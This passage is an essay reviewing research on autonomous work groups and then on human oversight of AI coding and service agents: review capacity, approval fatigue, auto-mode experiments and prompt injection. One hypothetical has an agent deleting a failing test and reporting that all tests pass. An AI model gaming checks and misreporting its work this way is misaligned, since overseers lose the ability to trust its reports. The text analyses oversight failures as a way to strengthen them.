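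On average, all three improved after the change to semi-autonomous teams. The benefits were large where the organization had poor systems for reward, feedback and information, but the teams had no discernible effect where those systems were already good. Morgeson and colleagues had expected this because they saw teams and management systems as alternative ways of doing the same job. Employees who can't get useful information from managers can get it from teammates, so they gain more from a team than employees who already have a good information system.

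That result is in tension with Cherns's principle of support congruence, under which management's systems should reinforce the group. If groups and support systems substitute for each other, a group adds most where support is worst. Both could be true at different times. A team might make up for poor systems in its first year and then decline for lack of support, as many of Goodman's projects did. Morgeson and colleagues also studied perceptions of how people behaved, not their output, and employees who like a new arrangement may overstate their own effort.

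### Adding up the studies

By 1982, William Pasmore and colleagues had reviewed 134 sociotechnical experiments, but Charles cites their review, among several works, to support her point that surprisingly few robustly designed studies had tested the groups' effects statistically. According to Goodman's summary of American projects, satisfaction, attendance and skills usually improved, while productivity increased in about half of the experiments and stayed the same in the rest.

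A meta-analysis combines the statistics from separate studies to estimate an average effect and to see what makes the effect larger or smaller. Beekun's *Assessing the Effectiveness of Sociotechnical Interventions* (1989) applied this method to 17 studies and reported five patterns:

1. Productivity rose more when the groups were fully autonomous than when they were only partly autonomous or not autonomous at all.
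2. It also rose more when the change included an increase in financial incentives.
3. Gains were larger outside the United States.
4. Projects that also changed the technology had smaller gains in productivity, and a smaller drop in "escape behavior" such as absence.
5. The length of a project was related to productivity, but the relationship was a curve, not a straight line. Beekun took this as evidence against the view that the gains were temporary and came from the Hawthorne effect, in which people improve because they know someone is studying them.

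Five patterns are a lot to draw from 17 studies. An equal split leaves only eight or nine studies on each side of a comparison, and the patterns may overlap. If the American projects were also the ones with weaker incentives, for example, the second and third patterns could be a single pattern counted twice. Rushton fits both, since it was American, paid a flat top rate and made only a slight gain.

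*The Effects of Psychologically Based Intervention Programs on Worker Productivity* (Guzzo, Jette and Katzell, 1985) combined studies of 11 types of intervention and found that productivity rose by nearly half a standard deviation on average. If productivity follows a bell curve, that gain would move someone from the middle of the workforce past roughly two-thirds of colleagues who had no such program. The programs varied widely, so the average gives some idea of the gain that is normal for programs of this general kind, but it is not an estimate for autonomous groups. According to Morgeson and colleagues, financial incentives had a larger effect in that meta-analysis than work redesign did.

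Reviewers in the 1990s were no more confident. Cordery concluded in 1996 that the effects on performance were "modest and variable", and other reviewers that year thought the results depended heavily on the situation.

### Kelly's case for pay and harder work

In *A Reappraisal of Sociotechnical Systems Theory* (1978), John Kelly re-examined the original case studies and argued that sociotechnical researchers had seriously underestimated how much pay incentives contributed to their results. He also thought that what they did in practice had little to do with joint optimization. He suggested calling it the intensification of labor instead, meaning that employers got more work out of each person. In his view, groups received only as much autonomy as the employer's economic aims allowed.

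Kelly (1979) developed this into a general theory in his doctoral thesis, *Job redesign*. He attributed improvements in performance to pay, control, better methods and the elimination of labor, and he thought greater enjoyment of the work itself explained the improvement for only a minority of employees. He also expected attitudes and behavior to change separately, so that people might become happier without producing more. He argued that the changes harmed workers through harder work and job losses.

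Beekun's result on incentives supports Kelly's point about pay, as does Goodman's observation that projects relying only on intrinsic rewards had not succeeded. At the Standard Motor Company in Coventry, England, large groups of workers called gangs ran much of the shop floor in the early 1950s, and the company had only 70 foremen for 12,000 workers. Trist counts the company as an example of self-regulation, but he also says a large output bonus "induced" the small groups within each gang to cooperate. The weavers in Ahmedabad also had new pay terms.

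None of this shows that pay explains everything. Beekun found that autonomy, too, went with larger gains, and an incentive-only theory has no particular reason to expect that. But nobody can rule out that the more autonomous groups were also the better paid. The cleanest solution would be to compare four kinds of group:

| | Old pay | New incentive |
|---|---|---|
| Old organization | A | B |
| Autonomous group | C | D |

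If Kelly's explanation is right, B should do nearly as well as D, and C should do little better than A. If autonomy itself matters, C should clearly beat A. Most of the famous case studies compare only A with D, so they can't show which explanation is right. The East Midlands miners, who were paid a flat day wage, were closer to C and apparently did well, but the evidence on them is limited.

The duration result is of limited use for this argument. It counts against early enthusiasm as the explanation for the gains, but Kelly never relied on that, and a bonus or a smaller payroll can raise productivity for years. Long-running projects are also a select group, because companies tend to close the failures early. At least three-quarters of Goodman's projects had ended after about five years, so the survivors can't represent the rest.

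The result on technological change is a problem for joint optimization. If the best results come from changing people's jobs and the technology together, projects that changed both should have done better than those that changed only the jobs, but they did worse. One possible explanation is that new machines reduce output for a while because they break down and workers have to learn to use them. Another is that a project can install machines and form groups without designing one with the other in mind. Groups and new looms did work well together in Ahmedabad's automatic sheds. Even so, the meta-analysis offers no evidence against Kelly's claim that joint optimization bore little relation to actual practice.

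This only partly supports Kelly, though. He listed better methods among the causes of improvement, and new technology often brings better methods, so he might also have expected larger gains in those projects.

The best evidence for Kelly's theory was published after he had finished his thesis. In 1986, Wall and colleagues reported that workers had become more satisfied without performing better, and that the company had saved money by doing without supervisors. Seven years earlier, Kelly had described both attitudes diverging from behavior and savings from eliminating labor. The 1986 results support his theory more strongly than his reinterpretation of old cases does, because he could not have fitted the theory to results that did not yet exist. However, they lack evidence for another part of his theory, that work intensified. Wall and colleagues found no change in mental health, whereas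 much harder work might be expected to cause some strain.

Sociotechnical theory also predicts that self-regulating groups need fewer supervisors, so the savings at the confectionery plant are consistent with both that theory and Kelly's explanation. But the lack of any improvement in motivation or performance favors Kelly's. The evidence as a whole suggests that autonomous groups can take over much of a supervisor's work and that most people enjoy doing so, but that large increases in output usually require something else, most likely pay.

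Like the Durham comparison, these studies provide little evidence about variance control at source, because too much else changed at the same time. Studies of operators who fix their own machines come much closer to isolating its effect.

### Who wrote the reports

Much of the favorable evidence comes from people assessing changes they had helped to make. Rice suggested the groups in Ahmedabad, Engelstad supervised the work at Hunsfos, and Trist was part of the team at Rushton. Pruijt (1996), in *The Fight Against Taylorism in Europe*, a study of attempts to move away from narrowly divided work, notes that researchers in this movement commonly combined research with consultancy. A consultant-researcher sees more of a workplace than an outsider would and can explain why something happened, but also has a client, a reputation and often a cause to protect.

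Goodman and Trist both knew the Rushton project, so the difference between their assessments is useful here. It is only one case, and "comparable to Britain" may have meant that the results went in the same direction. But Goodman, who had no stake in the design, judged the project less favorably.

Selective reporting could distort the measured success rate as much as bias in any single report. Suppose companies carry out 100 projects and half of them raise productivity. If someone writes up 80 percent of the successful projects but only 20 percent of the unsuccessful ones, the literature will contain 40 successes and 10 failures. Even a careful reviewer will then find a success rate of 80 percent instead of 50. Nobody knows the actual percentages for sociotechnical projects. But companies have little reason to publicize a failed reorganization, and consultants have even less, so Goodman's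 estimate that about half of the experiments raised productivity is probably too high for projects in general.

Pruijt also found that reviews of government programs to humanize work generally described the policies without establishing what had changed on the shop floor. A project may therefore count as a success for autonomous groups even if the groups had little autonomy in practice.

### A randomized trial in Indian textile plants

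None of the comparisons of autonomous groups described above assigned people or workplaces at random. In *Does Management Matter?*, Bloom, Eifert and colleagues (2011) did so with a different kind of change, at 28 cotton-weaving plants owned by 17 firms near Mumbai. An international consulting firm spent a month diagnosing problems at all the plants, then four more months helping the randomly chosen treatment plants put its recommendations into practice.

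The consultants introduced 38 standard practices, such as regular maintenance, tidy factory floors, organized inventories and records of the reasons for breakdowns. Productivity rose by 11 percent in the treatment plants, and profits by about $230,000 a year. Randomization makes it unlikely that better workers or keener managers explain the difference between the plants. However, only 17 of the 66 firms the researchers approached agreed to take part, and firms that refuse free consulting may respond to it differently.

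These plants did not form autonomous groups, so the trial is not evidence for or against them, but it helps put the Durham result in proportion. Five months of professional help raised productivity by about a tenth in badly organized factories, and the adjusted advantage of the composite miners in Durham was about twice that. The two figures measure different things, and work groups may have had more to fix in Durham, but an effect that large from organization alone would be remarkable.

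Much of the improvement also came from specifying work more fully. Many of the firms had no standard operating procedures or formal quality control, and the consultants introduced both. The new records classified defects by shift, loom and design, which helps people trace a fault to its source. With better information, the owners delegated more decisions about hiring, investment and pay to their plant managers. Delegation therefore increased along with formal procedures, though it reached managers and not groups of weavers.

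### The studies in order of strength

The following order applies only to the claim that autonomous groups improve how well the work gets done. Bloom and colleagues used the strongest design of all but did not test this claim.

1. **Wall and colleagues, 1986.** They had comparison groups, followed them over time and measured performance separately from satisfaction. The additional training makes their null result for performance more telling, since the employees had two possible reasons to improve.
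2. **Morgeson and colleagues, 2006.** Separating teams from training was a real advance, and so was finding out where teams help. Their reliance on perceived behavior keeps them out of first place.
3. **Cohen and Ledford, 1994, and Cordery and colleagues, 1991.** Both used comparison groups. The first offers the best evidence in favor of better performance, although it rests on ratings. The second is more valuable for its bad news about absence and turnover.
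4. **Rushton.** Goodman was independent and followed the project for three years, but it was a single mine, and the company changed pay, staffing and training along with authority.
5. **Beekun, 1989.** A meta-analysis would normally rank near the top. This one depends on 17 studies of uneven quality, and its comparisons between them are not experiments. It is a better guide to what went along with success than to what caused it.
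6. **Durham.** The records are detailed, but Trist and colleagues believed in composite working and compared only one panel of each kind.
7. **Ahmedabad and the Norwegian experiments.** These show that autonomous groups can work for years in very different countries. With pay changing in Ahmedabad and favorable sites in Norway, they are weak evidence of how much the groups themselves improved performance.

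## Can principles made for human work groups be applied to AI agents?

The groups in the mines, weaving sheds and factories consisted entirely of people. Before applying lessons from them to an AI agent, a designer has to decide where the agent belongs in a sociotechnical system, because that decision changes how the principles apply.

The simplest answer is to treat AI agents as part of the technical subsystem, which already includes software. *From Replacement to Orchestration* (2026), a proposal for using agents in corporate research, puts agent frameworks there alongside cloud laboratories and simulation platforms. On this view, an agent is like an automatic loom. The work group is the people who run it, and managers should design their jobs and the agent together.

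If the agent belongs to the social subsystem instead, it is a member of the group, and Cherns's principles apply to it directly. It should have several skills, get the information it needs to act, and deal with variances itself. But under the eighth principle, jobs should also offer social support and a desirable future, and it is unclear what either would mean for a coding agent.

Treating an agent as a group member rather than a machine also affects what counts as controlling a variance at its source. Suppose a coding agent breaks a test, detects the failure, and repairs the code two steps later. If the agent is a group member, the group has controlled the variance where it arose. If it is a machine, it has only corrected itself, and the designer still has to ask which person will first encounter the errors it doesn't detect.

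In *Working with Agentic 'Teammates'*, Qadri, Denton and colleagues (2026) reject both answers and call agents a new kind of "non-human organizational actor". They studied Team Agent, which could post in a team's chat, file bug reports and schedule meetings without waiting for a request. More than 20 teams at a large technology company used it over five months, and the researchers interviewed 17 people from 11 of those teams. The agent's developers co-wrote the paper, but the interviewers had no part in building the agent and did not share the raw interviews with the developers. A study like this can show what goes wrong and why, but it can't measure how often problems occur.

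It seems better to treat agents as part of the technical subsystem, since only people can hold a job, earn pay or take the blame. Organizations can still borrow practices from human teams where there is a specific reason to expect them to work with agents. If agents are a third category, alongside people and technology, organizations need new rules about what agents may do and who answers for them. That may well be the case, but studies of mines and factories offer no evidence about a third category.

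### Should people treat an agent as a team member?

Schneier and Sanders (2026), in *AI & Humans*, argue that managers can run agents largely on old principles of human management. Their main example is Anthropic's Claude Research, in which a lead agent divides a question among other agents. Anthropic advised giving each agent a clear objective, an expected form of output, guidance on tools and some boundaries, much like the advice in a manual on delegation. But Anthropic also reported that such systems were, at the time, a poor fit for work in which the agents depend heavily on one another. Composite teams did well in longwall mining, which was that kind of work. The example therefore supports applying advice about delegation to agents, but not building a composite team out of them.

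*AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) makes a different case, based on soldiers who handle military dogs. It recommends that people regard AI systems as teammates, though it concedes that the systems are not yet agents in the full sense. It also recommends that handlers help with troubleshooting and repair to learn why things went wrong. This is good advice, but it applies equally to people who work with ordinary machines, such as looms.

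The main objection to the team metaphor is that it could lead people to lose control. Xu (2025), in *Human-Centered Human-AI Interaction (HC-HAII)*, attributes this worry to the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman and takes it seriously. Xu still favors collaboration, provided that people continue to lead and make the final decisions, but admits that current AI is not yet an effective collaborator. However, a team in which one side always makes the final decision is very different from a composite mining team, whose members regulated their own work.

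The many experiments on human-AI teams provide only limited evidence. Qadri and colleagues cite a review of 53 of them by Hughes and Habli, who found that in nearly half, one person gave commands to a single AI assistant that never acted first. Many experiments also use strangers who come together only for the study.

Team Agent's users disagreed about what it was. One team gave it a name and female pronouns, while a member of another said, "My teammates are humans, Team Agent is not a human." The clearest harm came from its resemblance to a colleague. When someone asked for help in a chat and the agent replied, other people assumed that somebody was dealing with the problem and didn't respond, although the person who described this said the agent was not helping at all.

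### What the composite miners had

The composite miners had a shared bonus to protect. An agent has no bonus to lose and no next shift to work, so it is closer to a filler on the conventional panel. Team Agent created unnecessary work for others, much as those fillers did. It mistook successive versions of documents for contradictions and added many comments to them, which developers then spent a morning sorting out. A company can tie a person's pay to an agent's results, but that gives the incentive to the person, not the agent. If pay explains much of the success of autonomous groups, as Kelly argued, agents lack one of the main reasons those groups succeeded.

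Agents only partly meet the second condition, tacit knowledge of the work. They can have more general programming knowledge than anyone on the team, and Team Agent found one bug in a way that a user thought no human would have tried. But it missed things that everyone in the office knew. It tagged a vice president in 16 engineering bugs, and it shared a link to a colleague's unfinished poster because the file was in a team folder. Teams can write down some of their customs, but others depend on judgment. One user said that even engineers could not always tell which information should stay within the group.

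Members of a composite team could also watch and judge one another. The men on No. 2 Panel relied on this when they chose who would do the most important jobs in dangerous conditions. Agents are harder to judge. One of Team Agent's users pointed out that it did some things very well and others very badly, a combination that is rare in people, so success at a hard debugging task is weak evidence that an agent can manage an easier job. The agent also monitored people in ways they disliked. It sent private messages about their tone, and some users moved sensitive conversations to places where it couldn't read them, which made the shared channel less useful.

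The principle of learning on the job applies better to agents, if people can see what the agent has learned. Team Agent kept a separate memory for each team, but when one user told it to respond less often, it agreed and the user did not know what had changed in its memory. Several users thought an agent should earn its autonomy as a new employee does, and one team gave Team Agent only low-stakes tasks in its own chat, where mistakes were easy to correct.

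Accountability does not carry over to AI agents. Davis, Hughes and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging socio-technical systems to tackle grand challenges*, describe Quenda-bot, a robot that drives long screws into timber boards. They note that safety on a building site relies partly on individual accountability and the threat of sanctions, which have no effect on a robot. Quenda-bot could read a building's digital plans but could not safely move around the site alone, so the designers paired it with people, and together they installed 300-millimeter screws faster and more accurately than experienced workers did. The people in such a team have to be accountable for all of its work, including what the robot did.

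A principle should therefore apply to agents when the reason it worked for people does not depend on something agents lack. Getting information to whoever must act is useful whether or not the agent has a stake in the result. The case for controlling variance at its source applies only in part. The worker closest to a problem often knows most about it, and an agent that has just read the failing code may too. But the composite miner also had a reason to care whether he left the problem behind, and an agent may not.

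### What the miners never had to deal with

A mining team could not double in size overnight, but Schneier and Sanders point out that a company can add agents instantly and that agents can retry a task within milliseconds. Microsoft Research built a system in which up to five teams of agents raced to finish the same task. It was about twice as fast as a single team and used about twice as much computing. The people who check the work don't speed up to match. If each agent finishes a change every 20 minutes and a careful review takes 10 minutes, one developer can oversee two agents and do nothing else. With a third agent, either the reviews pile up or they become less careful.

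Those agents may also be copies of the same model. Suppose that two miners inspect a roof and each misses one dangerous crack in ten. If their mistakes are independent, both miss the same crack only 1 percent of the time. Two copies of a model may make the same mistakes, in which case both miss it 10 percent of the time and the second inspection adds nothing. In general, if each inspector misses a fraction *p* of the cracks and *r* is the correlation between their misses, the chance that both miss a given crack is

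*p*² + *r* *p*(1 − *p*).

With *p* at 0.1 and *r* at 0.5, this is 5.5 percent, more than five times the figure for independent inspectors. A company would have to measure *r* for its own agents, and different instructions or a different model might lower it. A group of identical copies therefore has spare capacity but lacks the variety of skills that multifunctionality requires.

A supplier's update can change every copy of an AI agent at once. A mining team gained and lost men one at a time, so most of what its members knew about each other stayed true. An agent that has earned a team's trust over six months may behave differently after an update, and its record is then partly that of a different system. Trist's procedure for analyzing variances can cover this, since it includes identifying variances that come from neighboring departments. The supplier is like a neighboring department, except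 that the company using the agent has no authority over it. A cautious company would repeat its tests after each update and withdraw some of the agent's permissions until the agent passes.

Finally, miners could check a report by walking to the face, where the next shift could see any coal left behind. An agent's work often reaches its overseer as a summary that the agent wrote. The agent may report that all the tests pass without mentioning that it deleted the one that failed. Sending information first to the person who must act doesn't help if the information is wrong, so overseers need a record that the agent cannot edit, such as an automatic log of its commands.

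### From production steps to deliberations

Long before AI agents, sociotechnical designers had trouble applying their methods to office work. Calvin Pava, a student of Trist's who taught at Harvard, addressed this problem in *Managing New Office Technology* (1983). *Calvin Pava* (Austrom and Ordowich, 2018) gives a sympathetic account of his ideas. Pava argued that none of the older method's assumptions held for non-routine work such as research or management. The method assumed that work had definable inputs and outputs and followed a fixed sequence of steps, that variances passed only from earlier steps to later ones, and that the workers identified with a single group.

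Pava replaced the production step with the deliberation, which covers all the thinking and communication that make an unclear issue clearer. A deliberation can include meetings as well as time spent alone with the data. An analyst identifies the important topics, the forums in which people discuss them, and who takes part or ought to. Pava also replaced the permanent work group with discretionary coalitions, temporary alliances in which people who need each other but want different things work out a trade-off.

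In the case of the online shop's double charges, one topic for deliberation is whether to block a suspicious second payment or let it through and refund it later. The developer, the payments team and customer support may all want different answers. If the agent decides in the middle of a task, the developer might learn of the decision only through an approval prompt. The prompt is a poor forum for deliberation because it includes only one person and shows only one command.

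Pava's discretionary coalition suits agents better than the composite team does in one respect, because its members need to understand each other's positions but don't need to share a goal or a group identity. An agent can help by gathering facts or setting out options, but it can't be a member because it has no interests of its own to trade. Pava also noticed that in knowledge work it was hard to tell the technical subsystem from the social one, since both consisted largely of what people did, so the uncertainty over which one agents belong to is partly an old problem.

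The evidence for his method consists mostly of case studies. At a microcomputer company, a redesign created six regional customer-support teams. A year later, customer satisfaction had improved significantly, and the teams scored unexpectedly well on measures they had helped to set. There was no comparison group, and the company was growing rapidly. Ron Purser and colleagues later studied delays in corporate research and found that the variances were mainly barriers to knowledge: people lacked it, failed to share it, failed to use it, or had no common frame of reference. This list is more useful for overseeing agents than a list of production faults, although it comes from projects staffed by people.

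The British psychologist Chris Clegg updated the principles for the computer age in 2000. Ang, Sankaran and Liu, in *Advancing sociotechnical systems theory* (2025), count 19 of his principles and sort them into meta-principles about the nature of design, content principles about what a new system should be like, and process principles about how to design it. Clegg paid more attention than Cherns to information technology and mental work. He also discussed how to divide tasks between people and machines, which none of Cherns's nine principles addresses directly. He wanted systems simple enough for users to understand and manage. *Designing Socio Technical Systems* applies his principles to the design of a customer service system with several teams. This example illustrates how to use the principles but doesn't test whether systems that follow them fail less often.

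### Revising the principles for AI

*An intelligent sociotechnical systems (iSTS) framework* (Xu and Gao, 2024) proposes nine principles for organizations that use AI. Under several of them, people lead the collaboration, have the final say in decisions, and guide how they and the AI learn from each other. The framework covers four levels, from one person using an AI system up to society as a whole. It places agents in the technical subsystem but also describes AI systems as potential collaborators that share goals and trust with people, so it doesn't fully settle where an agent belongs.

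Xu and Gao also change joint optimization into "human-centered joint optimization", which considers only combinations of technology and social arrangement in which people keep final authority. This limit may reduce performance somewhat, but there are good reasons for it. People may value keeping authority for its own sake, or the measure of performance may leave out rare disasters that human control would prevent. Xu and Gao drew their principles from a literature review and say that they still need validation.

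Ang and colleagues go furthest in treating machines as teammates. They adapt 26 existing principles to human-robot teams and add eight, including cognitive workload, the management of unpredictable behavior, and adaptive autonomy, which means that the robot's freedom to act changes with the task and circumstances. They argue that the older principles were based on the assumption that technology was stable and people adapted to it, whereas people and intelligent robots now adapt to each other. The older theory does have this gap, and the principle about workload is particularly relevant to anyone who has to review an agent's work.

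The three authors drew up their list of 34 principles through structured discussions after observing robot design for three years. They assumed from the start that the robot was a peer, so their conclusions can't be evidence that it is one. They also say the principles need extensive practical testing, which will be even harder with 34 principles than with Cherns's nine.

Herrmann (2024), in *Comparing Socio-technical Design Principles with Guidelines for Human-centered AI*, began with better evidence. He and his colleagues had earlier condensed 17 papers into 13 categories, then checked these against 306 problems from 13 real cases in fields such as health care and manufacturing. This left eight heuristics, or rules of thumb. Visibility, meaning that people can see how the work is going, applied to more of the problems than any other heuristic. But only one of the 13 cases involved problems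 with AI. To update the heuristics, Herrmann compared them with 18 papers on AI guidelines. He argues for the resulting changes but did not test them.

Some of the additions are practical. Herrmann thinks that people as well as software should explain what an AI system does, so a user who doesn't understand its output needs an expert to ask. He warns that oversight takes effort and can cause stress, which designers have to weigh against its benefits. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) similarly points out that handing tasks to AI can create new ones for people. Herrmann also criticizes the sociotechnical tradition for concentrating on the people who work in a system and giving too little attention to fairness toward outsiders, such as the shop's customers.

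Sharon Parker and colleagues have proposed another revision, "co-evolving sociotechnical systems", in which people and technology keep adapting to each other. According to *Why AI systems fail without human-machine collaboration*, a summary of their paper in the university publication UNSW BusinessThink, Parker argues that explaining how algorithms work is not enough and that organizations should design systems that actively support human control. The proposal is a research agenda, so it has no results yet.

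Herrmann's advice on interrupting AI would be fairly easy to test. He argues that stopping an automated process completely can be dangerous, especially if some of the people involved don't know it has stopped, and that a temporary, limited intervention is often safer. A company could randomly assign some teams an agent they can only stop outright and others an agent they can also pause, then count how many interventions cause further damage.

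## Does designing the agent before the human job make oversight fail?

A company that picks an agent for how much work it can produce, and only then decides who will check that work, repeats the habit Trist objected to in the coal industry. Under joint optimization, it would choose the agent and design the human job together. Nobody has measured any loss from the usual order with AI agents, but an invented example shows how one could arise.

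### Two agents and two jobs

Suppose the online shop can buy one of two coding agents. Agent A makes small changes that are easy to read, while agent B produces more code in bigger pieces. The developer can approve the work at the end of each task or stay involved throughout by agreeing on the plan, following the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. The table gives the weekly value of each combination in points, after subtracting points for harm from errors and for the developer's time.

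| | End-of-task approval | Engaged overseer |
|---|---|---|
| Agent A: small, readable changes | 50 | 90 |
| Agent B: more output | 40 | 70 |

If the shop picks B for its output and then designs the best developer job it can around B, it gets 70 points. It would get 90 by comparing all four combinations first. Once it has committed to B, it can't recover the other 20 points by improving the developer's job.

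But A beats B in both columns, so the shop could have avoided its mistake without thinking about the developer's job, by judging the agents on what it cared about instead of on output. It has to choose the agent and the job together only when the better agent depends on the job. Suppose that B with end-of-task approval is worth 60 instead of 40. A shop that tries out both agents under its existing approval job now finds B ahead by 60 to 50. It buys B, improves the job later and ends up with 70. Even though it measured the right thing, it misses the 90 it could have had by choosing A and improving the job.

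The principle is hard to refute unless someone states the combined goal first. If a company chose B and was pleased with the results, a sociotechnical designer could reply that its measure left out the developers' boredom. If a company designed the agent and the human job together and did badly, the designer could say that it overlooked a better combination. To rule out both replies, the company might announce beforehand that it will count the fixes that still work after 30 days and subtract ten for every customer it wrongly charges. It also has to set the size of that penalty in advance, since a different one could reverse the ranking.

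### Thirty-six changes a day

Reviewers' hours don't grow with an agent's output. If the company designs the reviewers' job last, the job is whatever the agent doesn't do, and nobody has checked whether it fits into a working day. The principle of joint optimization therefore predicts that oversight will fail more often where an agent's output has grown and the human job is made up of leftover tasks.

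A reviewer who has six hours a day for reviews and needs 30 minutes to check a change properly can review 12 changes a day. If the agent delivers 36 a day, she can spend ten minutes on each, review 12 properly and accept the other 24 unexamined, or review 12 and make the rest wait. If they wait, the queue grows every day and the shop gains nothing from the faster agent. In general, with *H* minutes available and *n* changes that need *m* minutes each, she can properly review a share of *H*/(*nm*), up to a maximum of one.

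Whether she should skim all the changes depends on how quickly she can spot errors. If a full review catches 80 percent of errors, fully reviewing a random third of the changes catches about 27 percent of all errors. Skimming everything is much better if ten minutes is enough to catch half the errors in a change. If she needs 20 minutes just to understand what a change does, skimming might catch almost nothing.

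A designer who considered the agent and the job together would have more options. The shop could limit the agent to 12 changes a day or hire two more reviewers. It could also use an agent whose changes take only ten minutes each to check, so all 36 would fit into the six hours.

### Forty-five times as much code

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported in *When AI builds itself* that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day into the shared codebase in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company added that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because lines of code measure quantity. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, it put the average for the third quarter at more than 45 times the 2024 level. Montoro (2026) points out in *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre*, a report for the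 news site Infobae, that the filing doesn't define a contribution, so the two figures may not count the same thing.

If total review time had stayed the same, code that received 30 minutes of attention in 2024 would receive under four minutes at eight times the volume, and 40 seconds at 45 times. The actual reduction is smaller, because the engineers now mostly direct and review instead of writing code line by line. Someone who used to review for one hour in eight and now does nothing else could review eight times as much code at the old pace, but not 45 times.

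Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't keep up with Claude. This is safe as long as code waits for that review. The company has also added an automated reviewer that reads every proposed change. In a test on past changes, it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on claude.ai. Those bugs had got past the existing checks, so the reviewer is an improvement. But the test didn't measure whether people check less carefully when they know that software has already reviewed the code.

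None of these figures show how often oversight fails. Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected or taken over from Claude less and less over the past year, and that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended tasks rose by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76 percent. A version of Claude judges these sessions, and it counts a session as a success only if the agent didn't need correcting. The rate would therefore rise if overseers stopped noticing mistakes, as well as if the agent stopped making them. Most of the rise is probably real, because Claude has also improved a lot on tests with fixed goals. But measuring how many errors people miss requires knowing where the errors are.

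### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue is the tendency to stop reading approval prompts after answering many of them. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) treats a reviewer's attention as limited and compares a reviewer whose software asks for approval five times with one whose software asks hundreds of times. The first reads each request carefully, but by the three-hundredth harmless request the second is used to clicking "approve" and lets a malicious one through. Asking more often can therefore make the work less safe. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), Anthropic and the AI company Perplexity both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability in their responses to a US government consultation.

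Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, accepted 93 percent of approval prompts according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, and 97 percent according to the company's later *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These rates don't prove that users approve carelessly, because if 97 percent of the commands are safe, a perfect reviewer will also approve 97 percent.

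Anthropic therefore ran an experiment. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers for what they understood to be a coding study. They knew someone was evaluating them but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5 percent of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode, in which a second AI model approves or blocks the agent's actions, blocked 89 percent of the same commands.

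The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own customer database was at risk might read more carefully. Anthropic also had a product to promote. Testers who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, so the late group may contain more careless people, which could also help explain the decline within sessions. Still, real developers could catch dangerous commands at several times the testers' rate of 13.6 percent and miss half of them.

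The low catch rate on early prompts may matter more than the decline. Fatigue during the session can explain why testers went from catching 17 percent of the dangerous commands to 5 percent, but not why they caught so few at the start. They may already have had a habit of clicking through prompts, or assumed that nothing in a test could do damage. Or the job itself may have been at fault, since it repeatedly interrupted their coding task with security questions.

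Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, accepts that constant approval requests don't make people behave safely. But he notes that auto mode still let through 11 percent of the dangerous commands. He also wants more independent evidence that it resists prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. He would prefer to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on the reviewer's attention.

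### Trust, habit or a sensible decision?

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) examined how people's use of Claude Code changes with experience. New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, and the share rose to over 40 percent by about their 750th session. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic took this to mean that people come to trust the agent and replace step-by-step approval with active monitoring.

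That may be right, but interruptions are a poor measure of monitoring. More happens in each turn when the agent doesn't stop for approval, so even a user who is no more watchful will find more reasons to interrupt it. Claude sorted 500,000 interruptions by cause, and in 17 percent of them the agent had been slow, had hung or had done too much. In another 32 percent, the user supplied missing technical context or corrections, which is closer to oversight. People who reach 750 sessions are also a select group, since those who disliked the agent have left.

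The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they had grown more careless with experience. They said they approved prompts they recognized without much thought and sometimes skipped review when in a hurry. Repeated approval may therefore come from habit, fatigue or time pressure, even without any growth in trust.

An alert, skilled and honest worker may also have good reason to skip a check, if the job rewards skipping it. Suppose an error that gets through causes the worker 10 points of trouble, while checking causes 1 point and catches every error. If the agent gets 20 percent of tasks wrong, skipping the check causes 2 points of trouble on average, so the worker checks. If a better agent gets only 5 percent wrong, skipping causes half a point on average, so the worker stops checking, and the company receives errors in 5 percent of tasks instead of none. *Delegation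 and Verification Under AI* (2026)x works out a more general model with the same lesson, that a more capable AI system does not necessarily raise the quality of the work, because it can change how people choose to use it.

Collections of incident reports can't settle how much harm automatic approval does. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzes 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched on automatic approval in 80 of those cases, or 28 percent of all the reports, and the prompt was uninformative in 31, with some overlap. Anthropic reports that 25 percent of interactive Claude Code sessions start in a mode that bypasses permissions. The comparison is rough because the two figures come from different groups of users, but it doesn't suggest that automatic approval is much more common among failures than among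 ordinary sessions.

### Supervising an agent in customer service

Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*, report an experiment on people who oversee an agent in their normal work. In August 2024, the e-commerce company Alibaba randomly assigned 647 customer service workers to two groups. For 17 days, 302 of them supervised an AI agent as it handled routine chats, and they handled all other chats themselves. The other 345 handled every chat without the agent. Supervisors could take over from the agent at any time, and a monitoring algorithm handed them chats that seemed to be going wrong.

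Routine chats became 16.8 percent shorter, but customers rated them 0.41 points lower on a five-point scale. Customers were no more likely to come back within a week with the same problem. So introducing the agent succeeded if Alibaba's goal was speed, failed if it was customer satisfaction, and made no clear difference if it was solving problems. Anyone who chose the goal after seeing these results could justify any of these three conclusions.

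Wang and colleagues then compared the agent's chats with similar ones that the other group had handled:

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent finished alone | 35.0% | −64.6% | −0.86 |
| Algorithm called a worker because the agent couldn't solve the problem | 44.1% | +19.1% | no clear change |
| Algorithm called a worker because the customer was frustrated | 8.6% | +40.8% | −0.93 |
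| Worker stepped in unprompted | 12.3% | +9.5% | −0.52 |

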